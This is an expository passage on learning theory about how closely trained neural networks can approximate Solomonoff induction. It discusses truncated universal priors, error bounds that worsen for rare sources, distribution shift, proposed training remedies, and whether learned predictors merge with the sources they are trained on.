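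### Why the claim is too easy to satisfy

Sterkenburg's objection to the word "approximation" explains why the coin formula passes. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine whose truncated prior contains only that predictor. For the coin formula, the machine reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, the machine runs the coin formula. If it is 1, the machine skips the next 999 bits and runs the rest as an ordinary program. This machine is universal because it can run every ordinary program with 1,000 extra bits added to the front. But if programs must be shorter than 1,000 bits, it can run only the coin formula. Wan and Mei similarly build the language model into their machine, which runs the model when a program starts with a reserved prefix.

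Because of its length limit, the truncated mixture on this machine never starts predicting the alternating sequence of heads and tails accurately. The full mixture must do so after roughly a thousand symbols, since its total loss is at most about 1,000 bits plus the length of a short program for alternation.

Every truncation loses something in this way, and by Putnam's argument none converges on all computable sources, which is Sterkenburg's other objection. The ideal also provides no way to determine which of two feasible approximations is better. Two truncations may also fail to agree in the limit on data from a computable source, and Neth uses this to pose a dilemma for defenders of the method. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

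### How far the objections reach

Both objections are correct, and they refute arguments that let the machine depend on the predictor. They are much weaker against a claim that fixes the machine and the limits before measuring the error. On an ordinary machine chosen in advance, the coin formula is a bad approximation to any truncated mixture that includes the alternation program, because its regret on the alternating sequence grows by about one bit per symbol. Grau-Moya and colleagues met this condition by choosing a machine before training any networks on its output. Young and Witbrock also consider a more specific hypothesis, that transformers behave like mixtures over simpler machines, such as ones with a fixed number of states. It can be tested once somebody specifies the machines and their prior weights.

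The choice of machine still needs a justification. Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving the machine access to everything the observer already has, including data, software and programming languages. They call this the observer's information vantage point. A program then needs only enough bits to point to what is already available. For example, a reader who owns a copy of *Hamlet* can specify the text by its title instead of writing it out in full. If the observer has access to a better machine, its description is part of the available information, so the original choice matters little.

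For a pretrained model, the available information may include the training data or the weights, which gives Wan and Mei a reason to build the weights into the machine. But the theory can then describe only what the model learns afterwards, from its context. It can't show that training approximates Solomonoff's prior, because it starts from the result of training. Putnam's argument also still applies, since Solomonoff induction remains uncomputable even with access to stored information.

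Putnam's argument produces a source that the predictor misses, but it doesn't affect the guarantees for sources that the predictor includes. A computable predictor can therefore keep every guarantee that dominance provides, but only for a restricted class of sources.

### Guarantees over a bounded class

The truncated universal prior is the standard example of such a class. Dominance holds for finite mixtures of programs as well as infinite ones. In the version that Bushnaq analyses, every program has exactly $L$ bits and the same prior weight, and the machine stops any program that exceeds a limit on time or memory. Shorter programs still get more total weight, because a program that needs only $K$ bits appears $2^{L-K}$ times, once for each way of filling the remaining bits, which it ignores. Its total weight is therefore $2^{L-K}/2^L = 2^{-K}$, just as in Solomonoff's prior.

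The programs must output probabilities. If they made definite predictions, a single wrong one would eliminate a program, and a finite class could have none left.

The true source may be too slow or too long for the class. Bushnaq's bound then compares the mixture with any program $p$ that is in the class:

$$D(\mu \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; D(\mu \,\|\, p) + K(p).$$

The mixture's expected excess loss over the true source $\mu$ is at most that of $p$ plus the length of $p$ in bits. Suppose a 1,000-bit program within the limits loses 0.01 bits per symbol more than the true source. Over a million symbols, the program's excess loss is 10,000 bits, and the mixture's is at most 11,000. The guarantee is useful only if some program within the limits predicts the data well. Bushnaq notes that such programs seem to exist for much real-world data but does not explain why. Switching to another machine adds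 at most the length of a translation program to the bound, if the new machine has somewhat more time and memory.

A truncated predictor can have a very short program without contradicting Legg's theorem. A few lines of code can run every program of up to 100 bits for a trillion steps per symbol. By Legg's theorem, this predictor must miss some sequence that has a short program, and its own diagonal sequence is one example. The program for that sequence is short but far too slow for the class, since it has to simulate about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs for every symbol. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for complexity measures that take computing time into account. The truncated predictor is very complex by such a measure because it is so slow.

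### Can a fast predictor do as well?

The truncated mixture is computable but too slow to use, whereas a network produces each prediction in a single pass. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys what theorists know about closing this gap. The central notion is time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given number of steps.

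A 2026 theorem makes the large assumption that a fast randomized algorithm can distinguish strings that have a short and fast program from strings that have no short program at all. Under this assumption, another fast algorithm can predict every source that has a short and fast program. For a source with an $s$-bit program that runs in time $t$, the algorithm predicts the next block of $n$ bits to within an error of $\varepsilon$ at all but a fraction $\delta$ of positions, where the error is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. The running time is polynomial in all these quantities and in the number of blocks.

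The algorithm needs far more data than Solomonoff induction. With unlimited computation, about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ blocks are enough, which is a million for a 1,000-bit source when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1. The theorem requires about $n^2 s\,\varepsilon^{-6}\delta^{-5}$ blocks, or $10^{14}$ even when each block is a single bit. These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

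The proof starts from a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's prior, the distribution of outputs when a universal machine runs on random bits for a limited time. This distribution still dominates every $s$-bit source that runs within the time limit, meaning that it gives each string at least $2^{-O(s)}$ times the probability that the source gives it. Drawing samples from this distribution is easy, but prediction requires samples that begin with the observed history, and almost every random program prints something else.

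The known sampling method takes time exponential in the history's computational depth, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe a string when the program must also be fast. Depth can be proportional to $s$, which would make the method far too slow. The proof avoids this by cutting the history into long stretches and giving the random program all earlier stretches as input, so the program only has to reproduce the beginning of the current one. Once there are enough stretches, the depth of the current one given the earlier ones averages about $\log t$, and time exponential in $\log t$ is polynomial in $t$.

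The theorem's assumption is probably false, because it implies that a certain kind of one-way function does not exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Goldberg and colleagues state that under standard cryptographic conjectures, learning problems this general have no efficient solution, although narrower ones may.

A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret key into a long stream of random-looking bits. Suppose a 1,000-bit program consists of a generator and a 256-bit key. A truncated mixture that includes this program loses at most 1,000 bits on the whole stream. If the generator is secure, any fast predictor does hardly better than guessing, and loses about a million bits on the first million symbols. Training a network in advance does not help, because every stream can have a new key. So if secure generators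 exist, a network of practical size can have Solomonoff-style guarantees only for some class narrower than all sources with short, fast programs.

### From programs to network weights

These results concern mixtures over programs, whereas ordinary training searches over weights. In *Proof idea* (2025), Bushnaq sketched an argument that would connect the two: Bayesian learning over the weights of a recurrent network, or of a transformer that reads its own output, is equivalent to induction over programs with limited length, time and memory. Bushnaq labelled the post an early-stage sketch and asked readers not to take it too seriously yet.

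Some of a network's weights can simulate a universal machine while others store a program for it to run. A short program leaves many storage weights unused. If the unused weights can take any value without affecting the output, many more weight settings implement a short program than a long one. A uniform prior over weights would then favour short programs, just as a uniform prior over strings of a fixed length does, because a short program can be padded to that length in more ways.

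A detailed comment on the post objected that program length doesn't enter the theory automatically. With $d$ continuous weights, the standard Bayesian error bound contains a term of about $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, which grows with the number of data points $n$. The complexity of the source appears only in a constant term, and only if somebody has put it into the prior. Bushnaq replied that the architecture puts it there, and gave a provisional bound for weights of finite precision. In that bound, each bit of program length adds $f\,(\tfrac{9}{2} + \tfrac{5}{2}d')$ bits of error, where $f$ is the number of bits per weight and $d'$ is the width of the transformer's internal state. With 16-bit weights and a width of 1,000, this is about 40,000 bits, compared with one bit in Solomonoff's bound. Bushnaq attributed the large factor to an inefficient construction and hoped to reduce it.

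The difficulty is that even unused weights are constrained. An unused neuron will interfere unless its bias is strongly negative and the other weights stay too small to switch it back on. In the later post that derives separate bounds for programs and for weights, Bushnaq reports trying and failing to prove the connection for transformers that reason in written steps. Being able to simulate a universal machine might not even be enough for the connection to hold. Bushnaq expects it to fail for some families of functions with adjustable parameters, such as polynomials, because a uniform prior over polynomials is unlikely to resemble a prior over programs.

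Even a complete proof would apply only to Bayesian learning. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which Bushnaq regards as only an approximation to Bayesian learning that takes less compute. The two are known to differ on parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. A Bayesian learner can work out which bits matter from examples that gradient descent cannot learn from.

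## How training error changes the guarantee for each source

Putnam's argument does not apply to a source in the training mixture, and the exact mixture predicts a source of weight $w$ with total squared error at most $\ln(1/w)$. The regret bound behind this guarantee holds on every string, but a trained network only approximates the mixture, and the approximation gap $\eta$ is an average over the training distribution. A network can therefore match the mixture closely on average and still be far from it on the few sequences that a rare source produces.

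In October 2026, Li and Teng showed that training error weakens the guarantee for such a network, because the error on a source can grow by an amount of order $\eta/w$. This increase can be very large for a rare source, where $w$ is small, even when $\eta$ is too small to notice in the training loss.

### The bound for a single source

Let $S(\mu,\rho)$ be the total expected squared error of the predictor $\rho$ on data from $\mu$, the same quantity that Solomonoff's theorem bounds for the exact mixture. If $\rho$ has approximation gap at most $\eta$, then for every source in the mixture

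$$S(\mu,\rho) \;\le\; \frac{e \ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The leading constant is about 1.10, compared with $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for the exact mixture. The horizon does not appear in the bound, so the total is finite even on infinite sequences if $\eta$ stays finite.

The division by $w$ has a simple cause. Sequences from $\mu$ make up a share $w$ of the training data. If all of the network's excess loss falls on them, the average excess on a sequence from $\mu$ is $\eta/w$. This isn't yet a proof, because the network may give some sequences more probability than the mixture does, and such gains can hide larger losses elsewhere. Li and Teng deal with this by attaching labels to sequences:

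1. Give a sequence $x$ the label "from $\mu$" with probability $w_\mu\,\mu(x)/\xi(x)$, which is the weight of $\mu$ after Bayesian updating on $x$. Among sequences drawn from the mixture, a share $w$ gets the label, and the labelled ones have exactly the distribution $\mu$.
2. Label sequences drawn from the network by the same rule. Let $r$ be the share that gets the label and $\rho_1$ the distribution of the labelled ones.
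3. The label depends only on the sequence, so adding it leaves the divergence from the mixture to the network unchanged. That divergence splits into three parts, none of them negative: the mismatch between the shares $w$ and $r$, then $w\,D(\mu\|\rho_1)$, and a similar term for the unlabelled sequences. Hence $D(\mu\|\rho_1)$ is at most $\eta/w$.
4. The network gives every sequence at least $r$ times the probability that $\rho_1$ gives it. So $D(\mu\|\rho)$ is at most $\eta/w + \log_2(1/r)$.

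If $r$ equals $w$, the result follows with no extra constant. A smaller $r$ makes the logarithm larger, but the mismatch between $w$ and $r$ then accounts for part of $\eta$, leaving less of it for the source. In the worst case, this trade-off introduces a factor of $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58. Pinsker's inequality then converts log loss into squared error, as it did for the exact mixture.

Take $\eta = 0.01$, so that the network's expected loss on a whole sequence is a hundredth of a bit above the mixture's. With weights of exactly $2^{-K}$, the bounds are:

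| Program length $K$ | $\eta/w$ | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.16 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 bits | 10.2 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 20 bits | 10,486 | 13.9 | 11,520 |
| 30 bits | 10.7 million | 20.8 | 11.8 million |

The approximation barely changes the bound for a source with weight 1/16, and most of the increase comes from the larger constant. For the 20-bit program, the bound rises from about 14 to about 11,500. $\eta/w$ overtakes $\log_2(1/w)$ at about ten bits, because each extra bit of program length adds only one to the logarithm but doubles $\eta/w$. To keep $\eta/w$ no larger than the logarithm for the 20-bit program, training would have to reduce $\eta$ to 0.00002 bits. If $\eta$ exceeds about 0.53 bits, $\eta/w$ is the larger term for every source.

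The squared error at one step is at most 2, so a bound of 11,500 on the total squared error places no constraint on sequences shorter than about 5,760 symbols. For the 256-symbol sequences on which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks, a gap of 0.01 bits would constrain the error only for sources with weights above roughly one in 45,000. For sources with lower weights, the network could be completely wrong at every step without violating the theorem.

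### A predictor that reaches the bound

Perhaps a cleverer proof could avoid dividing by $w$. Li and Teng rule this out by building a predictor that has a small gap and fails on a rare source:

1. Choose a source that prints one fixed binary sequence, and an opening stretch $y$ of that sequence. Let $q = \xi(y)$ be the probability that the mixture gives to this opening. Dominance means that $q$ is at least $w$, and the construction works best if $q$ is close to $w$.
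2. Copy the mixture's predictions everywhere except at the $N$ positions that follow $y$ along the source's sequence. At those positions, give each symbol a probability of 1/2.
3. A sequence drawn from the mixture reaches any one of these positions with probability at most $q$. Replacing a binary prediction with 1/2 costs at most one bit, so the approximation gap is at most $qN$. Set $N$ to $\eta/q$, rounded down, and the gap is at most $\eta$.
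4. The source itself always begins with $y$, so it reaches all $N$ positions. At each of them the next symbol is certain and the predictor gives it 1/2, which adds 1/2 to the squared error. The total error is therefore at least $N/2$.

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $q = 2^{-20}$, the predictor guesses at random for 10,485 symbols in a row, and its total squared error is at least 5,242. Only about one training sequence in a million reaches these positions.

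We still need sources for which $q$ is close to $w$. Li and Teng use strings of $m$ ones, then a zero, then $m$ arbitrary bits. The number of ones at the start fixes the length, so no string is the beginning of another. There are $2^m$ ways to fill in the last bits, which is more than the number of programs shorter than $m$ bits, so at least one string $y$ has no program that short. For strings in such a set, the universal mixture's probability is at most a constant times $2^{-K(y)}$. Let the source print $y$ and then zeros forever. Its program is a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program for $y$, so its weight is also about $2^{-K(y)}$, as required.

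Such a source exists for every $m$, so the universal mixture contains infinitely many sources on which some predictor with gap $\eta$ has an error of order $K + \eta\,2^K$. No substantially better per-source guarantee follows from the size of $\eta$ alone.

### The average over sources

Averaging the error over sources by their prior weights gives a very different result. Li and Teng prove that the network's average squared error then exceeds the exact mixture's by at most $\eta \ln 2$, which is about 0.007 at $\eta = 0.01$.

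Both results can be true of the same predictor because rare sources add little to the average. The faulty predictor above has an error of 5,242 on a source with weight $2^{-20}$, which adds only 0.005 to the average.

The proof rests on a standard fact about variance. The average squared distance from a set of values to any number is their variance plus the squared distance from that number to their mean. After any history, the mixture's prediction is the mean of the sources' predictions, weighted by how plausible each source now is. In the earlier example of a constant source and a fair coin, the string 111 left the constant source with weight 8/9 and the coin with 1/9, and the mixture gave another 1 a probability of 17/18. Suppose a network says 0.9 instead. Its average squared distance from the two sources' predictions is

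$$\tfrac{8}{9}(1-0.9)^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(0.5-0.9)^2 = 0.0267.$$

Of this, 0.0247 is the variance of the sources around 17/18, which even the exact mixture has to accept. The remaining 0.0020 is the squared distance between 0.9 and 17/18. Multiplying by the probability of each history and adding everything up gives an exact identity:

$$\sum_\mu w_\mu\, S(\mu,\rho) \;=\; \sum_\mu w_\mu\, S(\mu,\xi) \;+\; S(\xi,\rho).$$

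Pinsker's inequality bounds the last term by $\eta \ln 2$. Averaging the bound for single sources would not have worked, because the average of $1/w$, weighted by $w$, is the number of sources, which is infinite for a universal mixture.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) uses the same decomposition for regression, where the network predicts an unknown function's next output from examples in the prompt. Wakayama and Suzuki call the two parts the posterior variance and the Bayes gap. Better pretraining can reduce the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which falls only as the prompt includes more examples.

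The identity also holds for log loss, where the average excess is exactly the approximation gap. It fails for the squared Hellinger distance, as Li and Teng show with two sources. One always prints 1 and has weight 3/4, and the other always prints 0. Only the first prediction matters, because the first symbol reveals the source. The mixture assigns 1 a probability of 0.75, but a probability of 0.9 would minimize the average Hellinger error. Since the mixture isn't at the minimum, a slight departure from it can raise the error in proportion to $\sqrt\eta$, which is much larger than $\eta$ when the gap is small.

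Li and Teng suggest that this contrast between averages and single sources helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks but poorly on some rare tasks, since benchmark scores usually average over many tasks. They draw a parallel with distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one. Earlier work found that distillation can improve average accuracy while harming rare classes. The theorems allow the same combination if the exact mixture is the teacher and the network is the student.

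### A different mix of sources at test time

Users rarely draw their tasks from the training distribution, but they don't usually spend all their time on one rare source either. Li and Teng's distribution-shift theorem covers the cases in between. Let the sources at test time have new weights $w'$, and suppose that none is more than $C$ times as common as it was in training. Let $\xi'$ be the mixture with the new weights. Then the network's average error under the new weights exceeds that of $\xi'$ by at most

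$$\ln 2\,\Bigl(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\Bigr)^2.$$

The two square roots correspond to two distances. The first is between the new mixture and the old one. The old mixture gives every string at least $1/C$ times the probability that the new one gives it, so predicting with the old weights loses at most $\log_2 C$ bits. The second distance, from the old mixture to the network, is at most $\eta$ on the training data. It is at most $C\eta$ on the new data, because no history is more than $C$ times as likely there as in the training data.

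When the weights don't change, $C$ is 1 and the theorem reduces to the average-case bound of $\eta\ln 2$. When all the test data come from one source, $C$ is $1/w$ and the theorem becomes a bound for that source. For the 20-bit program, this bound is 7,900, tighter than the earlier 11,500. It can't be much lower, because the faulty predictor's error is 5,242.

The theorem also gives a tighter bound on the average error across a family of rare sources than on the error for any one of them. Suppose a thousand sources each have a weight of one in a million. Together they make up a thousandth of the training data, so $C$ is 1,000 for a test on the whole family. At $\eta = 0.01$, the network's average error on the family is at most 28 above that of the family's exact mixture. For a test on any one member, $C$ is a million and the bound is about 7,600. Li and Teng apply the same theorem to a change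 of reference machine, where $C$ can be very large.

*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) gives an independent bound of similar form for regression, with the shift measured by the chi-squared divergence. Adding one to this divergence gives the ratio of new to old weights, averaged over the test distribution, whereas $C$ is the largest such ratio. The bound multiplies the training gap by this average ratio and takes the square root. For a test on a single source the average ratio is $1/w$, so the quantity under the square root is a close counterpart of $\eta/w$. Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with enough training data can make the gap as small as desired, and the error that any fixed shift can add then goes to zero. The same is true of Li and Teng's bound. But the gap has to shrink in proportion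 to the weight of the rarest source that matters.

### How small a gap of 0.01 bits is

The gap $\eta$ is the total excess loss over a whole sequence, so it can be large even when a network is nearly perfect at each step. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on Markov sources, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, and compared them with the exact Bayesian predictor. In one case, each symbol stood for a pair of hidden values, under a code that changed from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the best networks were about 0.002 bits per symbol worse than the Bayesian predictor. If the difference were that small at every position, it would still add up to about two bits over the sequence, which is 200 times the $\eta$ of the running example. At $\eta = 2$, the bound for a source with weight 1/16 is 39 instead of 4.6.

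Feder and Urbanke also distinguish tests that draw new parameters for every sequence from tests that hold some parameters fixed. Only the first kind tests the full prior and so measures the approximation gap. With fixed parameters, the network can beat the exact mixture, because the mixture is the best predictor on average over the prior, not for every parameter setting.

The gap also tends to grow with sequence length. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a family of models with one adjustable parameter. For any fitting method, there is some data source for which the divergence is at least $H/4m$ nats with a probability of at least one in four, where $H$ is the sequence length and $m$ is the number of training sequences. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, lowering this bound to 0.01 bits takes about 37,000 training sequences, even with only one parameter. In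 the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence at the end of training also grew in proportion to sequence length.

### Does training leave its errors on rare sources?

The lower bound shows that some predictor with gap $\eta$ fails badly on a rare source, but not that gradient descent finds such a predictor. A real network would probably handle the sources in Li and Teng's proof well. These sources print an irregular opening and then zeros forever, and a network that has seen many other sequences end in long runs of zeros should soon predict more zeros. To fail, it would have to recognize one particular opening and then start guessing.

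Wakayama and Suzuki study regression prompts whose inputs shift while the tasks stay the same. They prove that if both the network and the exact predictor respond smoothly to changes in the prompt, the average squared gap between them grows at most in proportion to the distance between the old prompts and the new ones. The bound doesn't depend on prior weights. But smoothness is a strong assumption for sequences printed by programs, where changing one symbol can completely change the correct continuation.

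A network can fail on a rare source in a less contrived way, by never learning it. Suppose a network has learned every source perfectly except one deterministic binary source of weight $w$, and treats that source's share of the data as coin tosses. Its gap over $n$ symbols is then at most $wn$ bits. For a weight of $2^{-20}$ and 1,000 symbols, that is less than 0.001 bits. A network with a gap of 0.01 bits could therefore have missed ten such sources, and its total squared error on each could be as high as 500, although the exact mixture's is at most 14. Training also puts little pressure on the network to learn one of these sources, because doing so would reduce the loss so little.

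Some experiments suggest that training proceeds in this way. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and Liu (2025) trained networks on several parity tasks at once. When some tasks were more frequent than others, the networks learned them one after another, and began to improve on some only when they had finished learning others. If training stops partway through, the remaining gap comes from the tasks the network has not yet learned.

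Language models also do worse on rare tasks. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that they would, even when the rare task is no more complex than a common one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). o1 was much better than earlier models at rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones, and it used fewer reasoning tokens on the common ones.

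This evidence is consistent with the $\eta/w$ term but doesn't establish it, because a perfectly trained network would also do worse on rare sources, by up to $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues similarly found that their networks had higher regret on sequences from longer programs. Nobody can compute the exact mixture for their data, so a perfectly trained network might have had just as much regret. A decisive test would measure the network's excess loss over the exact mixture separately for sources of different weights. In the worst case that Li and Teng describe, the excess would double each time the weight halves, until the network does no better than chance.

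### Learning from a finite training set

So far $\eta$ has been given. Li and Teng also ask how small it will be after training on $m$ sequences of length $n$. They show that it rarely exceeds the errors due to the architecture and the optimiser by more than a chosen margin. The probability that it does is at most

$$2d\,e^{-2m\tau^2 p_{\min}^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of possible sequences, $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest one, and $\tau$ is a tolerance that depends on the margin.

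The bound falls exponentially with the amount of data, but it can fall extremely slowly. If all binary sequences of 20 symbols are possible, there are about a million of them, so the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million. With a tolerance of 10%, bringing the bound down to 1% takes about $10^{15}$ training sequences, or a billion for each possible sequence. Each additional symbol multiplies this number by at least four. The bound requires this much data because the proof relies on every possible sequence appearing in training at close to its true frequency. With that much data, a lookup table would predict just as well, so the theorem does not explain how a network can do well on sequences it has never seen.

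The expected value of $\eta$ can be infinite however large the training set is, because training may select a model that assigns probability 0 to an outcome missing from the data. For example, all $m$ training tosses of a fair coin come up 0 with probability $2^{-m}$, and a model trained on them may assign probability 0 to a 1. Li and Teng avoid this problem by measuring the distance between the network and the mixture in squared error, which cannot exceed $2n$. Their other theorems still hold with this measure, but with different constants.

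Chen and colleagues use a similar example to argue that KL divergence is the wrong summary of a model's errors. It is the mean of a log ratio, so it becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an event that can happen, however rare. They instead count how often the model gives an outcome less than $1/N$ of its true probability. In their graph-reasoning experiments, the divergence grew with sequence length, but this count did not.

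Assumptions about smoothness lead to much more favorable rates. For a simplified transformer that averages over the examples in its prompt, Wakayama and Suzuki show that the average squared gap shrinks roughly as

$$(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of training prompts, $p$ is the number of examples in each, $d$ is now the number of coordinates in an example, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the exact predictor responds to changes in the prompt. With one input, one output and $\alpha = 1$, four times as many examples halve the leading term. With ten coordinates, it takes 64 times as many. These rates are realistic amounts of data for simple problems, but they describe the average over the training distribution. A rare type of task can still have a much larger gap.

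### Giving rare sources more weight

The most direct remedy is to train on more data from the sources that matter. If a share $\lambda$ of the training data comes from an important family, the shift theorem applies to that family with $C = 1/\lambda$, however rare the family was originally. If the 20-bit program makes up 1% of the new training data and training again reaches a gap of 0.01 bits, the bound on the error for that program falls from 7,900 to 8.9. The other sources make up the remaining 99% of the data, and the bound on their average excess rises from 0.007 to 0.034.

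Li and Teng apply the same calculation to fine-tuning, where a trained model is trained further on a new task. Developers often mix in some of the original data (replay) so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. With equal shares of old and new data and a gap of 0.01 bits, the bound on the average excess is 0.9 for each. A larger share of new data improves the bound for the new task but worsens it for the old ones. They think this also supports mixing real text with the output of random programs, as Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested. The guarantee for practical tasks then depends on the share of real data rather than on how probable those tasks are under a universal prior.

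Reweighting cannot help every source, since at most 100 families can each have 1% of the data. It may also make training harder. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from distributions with the same variance but different tails. Heavier tails make extreme tasks more common. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, they lowered error on tasks far from the typical ones and raised it on tasks close to them. With few training tasks, the advantage on distant tasks disappeared. In their theory, this happens because a heavier tail gives unusual tasks more prior weight, which lets the exact predictor identify them from fewer examples but means the network needs more training tasks to approximate that predictor.

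### Changing the training objective

Li and Teng's two other remedies replace the average loss with a different objective. They prove bounds for both but report no experiments.

One approach is to divide the sources into categories and train the network to minimize the largest gap in any category. If the divergence from category $j$'s own mixture to the network is at most $\eta_j$, the network's average error in that category exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta_j \ln 2$. This bound does not require dividing by the category's share. Only training requires the category labels.

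These gaps can only be made so small, because the network isn't given the category at test time. If $g$ categories produce entirely different sequences, their probabilities under the network add up to at most one, so at least one category gets $1/g$ or less and has a gap of at least $\log_2 g$ bits. A mixture that weights all categories equally achieves this gap for every category. With 1,000 categories, the gap is about ten bits, which adds at most 7 to the squared error, compared with the thousands that might otherwise be added for a rare source. But this limit doesn't apply to a source that is rare within its own category. The objective is also hard to apply to text, because it uses the excess loss in each category and nobody knows how much of a category's loss is unavoidable. Minimizing the largest raw loss instead would direct training toward whichever category is noisiest.

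The other proposal needs no labels. It raises each sequence's log loss to a power $p$ of at least 2 before averaging, so that a few very large losses count for more. With $p = 2$, a sequence with a loss of 100 bits counts a hundred times as much as one with a loss of 10 bits. If the network comes within $\eta$ of the best possible value of this objective, its error on a source is of order

$$\log\frac{1}{w} + \log(n+1) + \left(\frac{\eta}{w}\right)^{1/p}.$$

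For $p = 2$, a ratio $\eta/w$ of 10,486 thus contributes about 102. The comparison with ordinary training is only rough, since $\eta$ now measures a gap in squared bits. The new objective also has drawbacks. The bound grows with the horizon $n$, and the best predictor is no longer the mixture but one that shifts probability toward sequences with high loss. These include sequences from rare sources but also pure noise, whose loss training cannot reduce.

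## Whether learned predictors converge and agree over long sequences

The exact mixture's predictions converge to those of any source in it, and the two eventually agree about the whole future, which is called merging. Both results concern infinite sequences, but training uses sequences of a fixed length. Whether they carry over to a trained predictor depends on how its total excess loss grows with sequence length. If the total stays finite, merging still holds. No computable predictor meets this condition for the full universal mixture, and a predictor with a fixed context window fails to meet it even for coin tosses.

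### A finite total gap preserves merging

Suppose that a predictor $\rho$ has a total gap $\eta$ from the mixture $\xi$ over an infinite horizon. Take any event $A$ and compare the two distributions only on whether $A$ happens. Ignoring everything else about the sequence cannot increase the divergence, so with $a = \xi(A)$ and $r = \rho(A)$,

$$a\log_2\frac{a}{r} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-r} \;\le\; \eta.$$

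The terms that contain only $a$ add up to at least $-1$, and the term $-(1-a)\log_2(1-r)$ is never negative. Dropping it and rearranging gives

$$\xi(A) \;\le\; \frac{\eta + 1}{\log_2\bigl(1/\rho(A)\bigr)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, if the predictor $\rho$ assigns an event $A$ a probability of $2^{-100}$, the mixture assigns it at most about 1%. The bound goes to zero as $\rho(A)$ does, so every event with zero probability under the predictor also has zero probability under the mixture. This is the absolute continuity that the Blackwell-Dubins theorem requires. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* also lists finite total KL divergence among the conditions that imply absolute continuity. By dominance, each source is absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture, and therefore with respect to the predictor. So the predictor merges with every source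 in the mixture, however small its weight.

The predictor may take much longer than the exact mixture to merge with a rare source. For example, Li and Teng's faulty predictor still merges with the source because it goes back to copying the mixture after a long run of guesses. Those guesses could also start much later in the sequence without increasing the gap. The exact mixture's last mistake can also come arbitrarily late, but its total error on such a source is far smaller.

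Finite expected excess loss is sufficient for merging but not necessary. In Leike's example, a fair-coin predictor merges with a source that behaves like a fair coin only after its first 0. If the average wait for that 0 is infinite, the predictor's expected excess loss is also infinite, but the predictor still merges as long as the 0 is certain to arrive eventually. A 1977 theorem of Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev gives the precise condition. For two distributions that give every finite binary string positive probability, absolute continuity holds exactly when the squared Hellinger distances between their next-symbol predictions have a finite sum with probability one under the source.

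*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) shows that the largest disagreement about any future event either goes to zero with probability one or has some chance of going to one, the maximum possible.

### Every computable predictor has an infinite gap

Let $\rho$ be any computable predictor and $z$ its diagonal sequence, on which it never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2. Since $z$ is computable, the universal mixture includes a source that prints it, with some weight $w$. The mixture gives the first $n$ symbols of $z$ a probability of at least $w$, and the predictor gives them at most $2^{-n}$. Putting this event into the inequality above shows that the gap over $n$ symbols is at least

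$$wn - 1.$$

This grows without limit, so the total gap is infinite. Merging also fails, because the predictor gives the complete sequence $z$ probability zero while the mixture gives it at least $w$.

Li and Teng's theorem for the full universal mixture assumes a finite gap over an infinite horizon, which only an uncomputable predictor can have, so it does not apply to networks. But their proof also works separately for each finite horizon, and in that form it does apply. A network that never assigns zero probability to a possible sequence has a finite gap over $n$ symbols, which bounds its error over those symbols.

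The rate at which the gap must grow can be extremely small. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the program for the diagonal sequence is about 16 billion bits long, so $w$ is roughly $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The sequence would need more than $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ symbols before the bound rose above zero. The required rate is much higher when the network fails to learn a simpler source. For example, the coin formula $(h+1)/(n+2)$ never learns to predict alternating heads and tails. If a 20-bit program prints that sequence, the formula's gap from the universal mixture must grow by at least one bit per million symbols.

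Merging in the limit is still possible for a bounded class of sources. The mixture over a truncated class of programs is computable, and any predictor with a finite total gap from it merges with every source in the class. Instead of averaging over sources, a predictor can choose the single source that best combines a short description with a good fit to the data so far. This rule is called minimum description length (MDL), and *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) proves that it also merges with every source in a countable class. Li and Teng suggest using MDL to guide further learning when test sequences are longer than the training sequences, a case their theorems do not cover.

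### When the loss keeps growing, but slowly

Between a bounded total and one that grows in proportion to the horizon, a predictor keeps some weaker guarantees. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, replace the constant in dominance with a factor $c_n$ that may shrink as the sequence gets longer:

$$\rho(x_{1:n}) \;\ge\; c_n\,\mu(x_{1:n}).$$

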